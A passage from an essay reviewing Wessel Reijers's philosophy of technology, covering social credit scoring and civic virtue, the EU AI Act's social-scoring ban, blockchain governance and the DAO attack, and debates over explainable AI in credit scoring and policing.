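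The first concerns equality. Citizens ordinarily have the same rights whether or not they are useful to the government. Under cybernetic citizenship, what they can actually do depends on how well their conduct serves the government's aims. The three compare this with personalised pricing, in which a seller studies each customer and charges accordingly.

Scoring changes freedom because it turns citizenship from a secure status into something people must keep earning. During the pandemic, authorities in Shandong could lower someone's social credit for refusing to wear a mask or going to a party. A citizen who has to keep up such a record has less room and time for her own political initiatives.

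Reijers argues that scoring citizens shifts civic virtue from excellence to effectiveness. Effectiveness means doing what citizens must do for institutions to work, such as paying taxes, and external rewards can get people to do it. Citizens show excellence when they take part in political life for its own sake. He counts both as part of civic virtue, so he no longer has to deny that a dutiful taxpayer has any. He now objects that officials measure whether people pay their bills on time, treat this as the whole of virtue, and end up preferring obedient citizens to vigilant ones.

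Reijers and his co-authors concede much of what Daum said, though they don't cite him. They accept that China has no single master score and that its system is fragmented and varies in effectiveness. Yet when they describe how citizenship changes, they write of "generating a score that determines the conferring of rights", which fits some city schemes at most. One of their examples also suggests that such schemes can fail. Suzhou announced a "Civilization Code" that would deduct 50 points for driving through a red light and 100 for driving drunk, but soon abandoned it in the face of public criticism.

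They answer Daum mainly by predicting that cybernetic citizenship will consolidate as the passport did. They cite the sociologist John Torpey's history of the passport, which was disorganised and ineffective at first but became universal. The passport shows that this can happen, but many clumsy government schemes have never improved.

Reijers's argument in *Technology and Civic Virtue* (2023) relies less on China. He agrees with the criticism that virtue ethicists of technology have focused on individuals and neglected institutions, and he places civic virtue between the two. He distinguishes three levels at which a technology can affect civic virtue: reciprocal reputation building, the cultivation of internal goods, and excellence in the public sphere. He then applies these levels to technologies meant to cultivate civic virtue.

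A group of neighbours who repair each other's bicycles can illustrate the levels. Those who turn up reliably earn the others' trust. They may come to value doing the work well together, and one of them may later propose a new idea at a council meeting. An app that records attendance could help build trust, but it would add little to the pleasure of the work and would not obviously help anyone make such a proposal. In 2019 Reijers had grouped reputation with money as an aim foreign to virtue. Giving reputation a place within civic virtue makes his theory more realistic, but he can no longer reject a scheme just because people care how they look to others.

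### China's system now, and the European ban

Orgad and Reijers wrote in 2021 that China aimed to have all its citizens rated from a national database by the end of that year. China still has no national score for individuals. It also had not enacted a national law on social credit by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. Blacklists remain important. In *Disregarding Blameworthiness, Prioritizing Deterrence*, Chen (2024) still describes punishment as central to the restrictions on "trust-breaking" persons, and argues that it erodes individual autonomy.

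Much of the recent rule-making is about companies. In November 2025 China's main planning agency issued new measures on "credit repair", the procedure companies use to deal with negative records in the public credit databases. The measures took effect in April 2026, according to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025). In March 2026 the State Council's General Office released its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026). The consolidation that Reijers and his co-authors predicted may therefore be under way, but for businesses. This differs from his original worry about civic virtue, which a company's managers can lose but the company itself never had.

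Since February 2025, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned some social scoring. It prohibits AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the resulting score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. The ban covers companies as well as public authorities, but not lawful assessments for a specific purpose, such as a credit check based on someone's finances.

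The rule on unrelated settings is close to Reijers's complaint about jaywalking and train tickets, but his argument from Aristotle applies to more schemes than the ban does. A town that only rewards good deeds probably treats nobody badly in the Act's sense, and if its staff add up the points by hand, they aren't using an AI system. Its residents could still learn to help their neighbours for the sake of the concert tickets.

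## What does he say about rule by code and about AI that must explain itself?

A town that scores its residents can write and change the rules of the scheme, whereas enthusiasts for public blockchains promised systems in which nobody has that kind of control. Reijers examined this promise with De Filippi and Mannan. Their book *Blockchain Governance* (2024) asks how digital cash can be "trustless" and who makes decisions when a blockchain faces an emergency. The project's newsletter, BlockchainGov, describes the book as an introduction to the group's research, and the book's main themes also appear in the three authors' papers. Johannes Bennke (2025) gave it a two-page review in *MEDIENwissenschaft*, a German review journal for media studies.

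### Rule of code

The phrase "rule of code" builds on a legal distinction. Under the rule of law, the government must obey the law like everyone else. Under rule by law, a ruler uses the law to control people but isn't bound by it. *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2024) applies this distinction to software. A company like Facebook rules by code. Its staff can silence a user by changing a few settings in a database, and those settings don't bind the company.

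They argue that the code on a public blockchain applies equally to everyone, and that nobody, including the people who wrote the rules, can change them alone. This also makes blockchains hard for governments to control. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. The website went down, but people could still use the smart contracts behind it.

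A blockchain's rules are public, fairly stable and the same for everyone, so they meet much of what a minimal conception of the rule of law requires. The three authors add that these qualities don't make the rules fair. For example, whoever holds the private key to a Bitcoin wallet controls its coins, even if they stole the key.

They also concede that a few people often hold most of the power. A small number of mining pools control most of Bitcoin's computing power, and some applications let a handful of administrators jointly change the smart contracts. They reply that even these administrators must follow the code's procedure for changing the rules. This is a weak kind of equality, because if the procedure lets five people rewrite a contract, its other users depend on them much as Facebook's users depend on Facebook.

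In *Blockchain as a confidence machine* (2020), De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers argue that users of a "trustless" system still need to trust somebody. They distinguish trust from confidence, which is the expectation that a system will work as planned. A blockchain can give its users confidence that it will process a payment by the rules. But it works as planned only if miners, developers and others maintain it properly, and users have to trust them to do so.

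### The DAO attack

The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum in 2016. It had no managers. Investors were to vote on which projects to support, in proportion to the money they had paid in, and the contract would carry out their decisions. The fund raised about $150 million in a month. Before it had supported any project, an attacker exploited a flaw in the contract and drained more than $60 million. The contract sent a departing investor her money before it reduced her recorded balance, so the attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly.

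Members of the Ethereum community disagreed about whether this was theft. Some argued that the attacker had only done what the code allowed, and that the investors had agreed to the code. Others replied that nobody had intended the code to allow it. No court decided the matter, and a court order would have been hard to enforce because no bank or company held the money.

After heated discussion, developers released new software that moved the money to another contract, from which investors could withdraw it. Most of the network's computers adopted the change. A minority refused and kept the original chain running as Ethereum Classic.

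Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues (2018), in *Now the Code Runs Itself*, interpret such emergencies through a dispute between two legal theorists, Hans Kelsen and Carl Schmitt. Kelsen held that a law is valid if lawmakers followed the right procedure, whatever its content. He wanted to keep personal will out of the legal order as far as possible. Bitcoin is similar, since the network accepts a block if it passes a mathematical test, no matter who is paying whom. Schmitt objected that legal rules presuppose normal conditions, and that somebody, whom he called the sovereign, has to decide when conditions are no longer normal. Reijers and his co-authors distance themselves from Schmitt, who embraced Nazism, but they think anyone designing a self-running system has to answer his objection.

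The DAO attack supports Schmitt up to a point. The code had no procedure for returning the money, so people had to act outside it. But there was no single sovereign. Developers could only propose the change, and people who refused it kept a working network, an option most citizens don't have in a state of emergency. The episode also shows the limits of the rule of code, because Ethereum's users could rely on a contract's terms being final only until enough of them wanted an exception.

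People can also take over a system without breaking its rules. The book discusses the hostile takeover of Steem, a social media blockchain whose token holders elect the operators. In 2020 several cryptocurrency exchanges used their customers' tokens to vote in operators who favoured the platform's new owner.

### Outside the law?

De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers call an act "alegal" if it doesn't fit the law's existing categories and so shows that lawmakers could have drawn the boundaries differently. They take this sense of the word from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl. Gavin Wood, a co-founder of Ethereum, used it differently, to say that blockchains are neither legal nor illegal, like forces of nature. The DAO was alegal in Lindahl's sense, unlike laundering money with Bitcoin, which is simply illegal. The law usually recognises a company only after some country has registered it, but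 the DAO held its investors' money without belonging to any country. The three recommend regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which officials can check whether a project's technical safeguards do the same job as a legal rule.

The concept of alegality can make a practical difficulty look deeper than it is. Officials may struggle to find or punish the people behind a blockchain project even when they know how the law classifies their conduct. In July 2017, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the DAO's tokens were securities under existing law. Alegality seems more useful for questions such as whether a program can own property, where the law assumes the owner is a human or a registered company.

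### Must AI explain every decision?

Anyone can read the rules of a public blockchain, even if few people understand them. But even the developers of a neural network can't follow how it gets from an input to a decision. Many people conclude that AI systems must be able to explain themselves.

Scott Robbins, a philosopher now at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, objected in 2019 that people have to explain a decision only in exceptional circumstances, when its outcome calls for an explanation. He thought it unreasonable to hold AI to a stricter standard, and added that people can keep control over AI in other ways, for instance through legislation.

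In *AI Explainability, Temporality, and Civic Virtue*, Reijers, Matzner and colleagues (2024) accept that not every decision needs an explanation. They argue that whether a decision needs one, and what kind, depends on the human activity that the AI system affects. They distinguish these activities using Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which sorts speeches by whether they concern the past, present or future. In court, speakers argue about what happened, using memory and traces. At a public ceremony such as a funeral, speakers praise or blame someone in front of an audience. In an assembly, they argue about what the community should do next.

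The team pairs each setting with a kind of civic virtue. Courts go with civility, since both deal with the past. People learn civility because others remember how they behaved, an idea the team takes from liberal and republican thinkers such as Philip Pettit. Ceremonies go with MacIntyre's internal goods, which people can pursue only if institutions support the practices concerned. Assemblies go with Arendt's idea of political action, which needs a lasting public sphere. Reijers had already distinguished these forms of civic virtue in 2023, and the new paper ties each to a time.

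On this view, an AI system used for credit scoring should give explanations that would stand up in court, because a reputation rests on a record of past events and the lender needs historical proof. If a city used AI to run a mass online debate, the explanations would have to meet requirements of political conviction, which the team considers a higher bar. They conclude that the demands on explanation rise as AI enters politics.

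Much of this conceptual argument is convincing. A list of someone's past payments would not answer a citizen who asks why her city should build a tram line. The claim about rising demands is more doubtful. Criminal courts deal with the past, yet they set one of the strictest standards of proof. How much a person stands to lose seems to matter at least as much as how political the decision is.

### A refused application for credit

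*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* recounts how Bank of America refused a credit card to Joseph, a Californian with an excellent credit score of 820. US law requires lenders to give "specific reasons" for a refusal, and the bank's letter mentioned a second score, from a company called SageStream, which used a neural network trained on data that included phone and utility accounts and payday loans. Joseph asked SageStream how it had calculated his score and got no satisfactory answer.

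By the standard of the 2024 paper, Joseph should learn which records counted against him, not just the name of a score, so that he can check whether they are his and are correct. If one of them lists a phone bill as unpaid and he did pay it, he can dispute the record.

But Joseph may also ask whether a payday loan reflects badly on him, which is a question of praise and blame. Whether lenders should use phone records at all is a question about the future, for citizens and legislators to settle. SageStream couldn't answer that question by telling Joseph more about his score.

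The case also shows that credit scoring is hard to assign to the past, present or future alone. A lender looks at a person's past to predict whether they will repay, and the result affects that person's standing now.

### Explanation as rhetoric

In *Explainable AI as a Rhetorical Technology*, Reijers (2026) responds to critics who suspect that explainable AI is unfeasible or even misleading. He asks whether it might be mere rhetoric, and argues that it is a rhetorical technology but that this doesn't necessarily make it undesirable.

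Reijers goes back to Plato's attack on rhetoric in the *Gorgias*, where Socrates compares it to cookery, which pleases the body but doesn't heal it as medicine does. Aristotle answered that rhetoric, like strength or wealth, can do great good or great harm, and that people with a just cause may lose if they argue it badly. Reijers treats rhetoric as a drug that can poison political life or cure it. He argues that explainable AI does good if it cultivates the civic virtues that belong to its context.

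His examples are predictive policing, credit scoring and prediction markets, and he names domination, conformism and political recalcitrance as the risks. The abstract lists both in the same order as the court, the public event and the assembly. It doesn't match them one by one, but the order suggests that predictive policing now corresponds to the court and that credit scoring has moved to the present.

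Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen or who may commit them, but an officer who stops a man has to justify the stop with evidence that existed before it. The explanation limits what the police can do to him only if he can check and challenge that evidence. Otherwise it just lends authority to their power over him, which is roughly what Pettit calls domination.

Explanations of credit scores carry a different danger. An applicant who learns that certain purchases lower her score may stop making them, and over time arrange her life around the score. Reijers raised the same worry about social credit in 2019, arguing that scoring rewards conformity. A fuller explanation could make the problem worse, because the applicant would know more precisely what to conform to.

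In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 70 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 70%. An AI system that explained such a forecast could give citizens something to discuss. Reijers presumably uses "political recalcitrance" to mean that citizens become unwilling to discuss the forecast, for instance because they treat it as settling the matter.

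His test leaves it unclear how accurate an explanation has to be. A police force could make residents more cooperative by giving them a simple, reassuring account of its software, even if the software worked quite differently. In settings like a court, the requirement of historical proof rules this out. Reijers needs a similar requirement for the other settings, because without one a false but useful explanation might pass his test.

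He can argue from concepts alone that explanations serve different purposes and that rhetoric is not always bad, but he needs evidence from users to show whether a particular explanation makes people more civil or more conformist. Researchers could give some refused applicants reasons and others only the decision, then follow what both groups do over the next year.

*Preference for explainable AI* reports that people making credit decisions strategically avoid explanations that would reveal racial or gender bias, and undervalue explanations that would make their decisions more accurate. Explanations are unlikely to cultivate a sense of justice in lenders who prefer not to see them.

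Reijers has also co-written two book chapters on the subject, which Paderborn University lists among his latest publications. "Explainability and AI Governance" (2025), with Matzner and Alpsancar, treats it as part of the governance of digital technology. "Values and Norms in sXAI" (2026), with Alpsancar, is about social explainable AI, the Paderborn centre's approach.

### Can current methods explain enough?

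Robbins (2025) makes a stronger objection in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, published in a journal collection that Reijers co-edited. The paper covers methods that researchers use to explain a single output of an opaque model after the fact. SHAP, one of the best known, gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the result. Robbins argues that such explanations have no ethical value, though scientists may learn something from them.

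He thinks people don't need an explanation of an AI system's output if they can check it independently. When a system classifies a mole as cancerous, the doctor will order a biopsy, which settles the question. This reasoning works for warnings, but a doctor who is told that a mole is harmless may not order a biopsy, and an explanation could give her a reason to doubt the result.

Nobody can check in this way whether a job candidate was really the best, or whether a bank was right to refuse a loan. Robbins agrees that people would need an explanation in these cases, but denies that current methods can give them a useful one. Developers use machine learning to find patterns that people can't put into words, so nobody can check an explanation in ordinary words against the pattern it is supposed to describe. SHAP might show that race counted against a loan applicant, and the lender could then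 reject the result. More probably, the model would use an address, a name or some combination of features that nobody recognises as a substitute for race.

Robbins is right that a list of factors can't prove the absence of discrimination, but the list can still be useful. Joseph needs only one false record to have grounds for a complaint. People can also test an explanation to some extent without understanding the model. If the explanation includes an unpaid phone bill, the lender can remove the bill from the data, run the model again and see whether the score changes.

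Robbins also cites an experiment in which participants with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning classified cases, some with SHAP explanations and some without. The explanations confused them and did not improve their results. Ordinary loan applicants would probably find them no easier. However, the experiment measured how well people classify cases, whereas an applicant wants to challenge a decision. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, a paper in the same collection, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) base rights to explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision.

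Robbins recommends avoiding opaque models wherever people need to understand the decision. In his deliberately crude example, a lender approves anyone who earns more than €5,000 a month, or more than €3,000 with no debt, and refuses everyone else, so a refused applicant would know exactly why. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) is less restrictive. It allows opaque systems to support even high-risk decisions, provided that people do more than check the outputs and can explain the decision themselves. For example, a loan officer could use such a system to find missing documents and then decide on grounds she can state.

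Reijers could accept either proposal, because he is mainly asking what kind of explanation people should get, while Robbins is mainly asking whether current methods can provide it. If a lender owes Joseph historical proof and can't get it from a neural network, it shouldn't use one to decide on his application.
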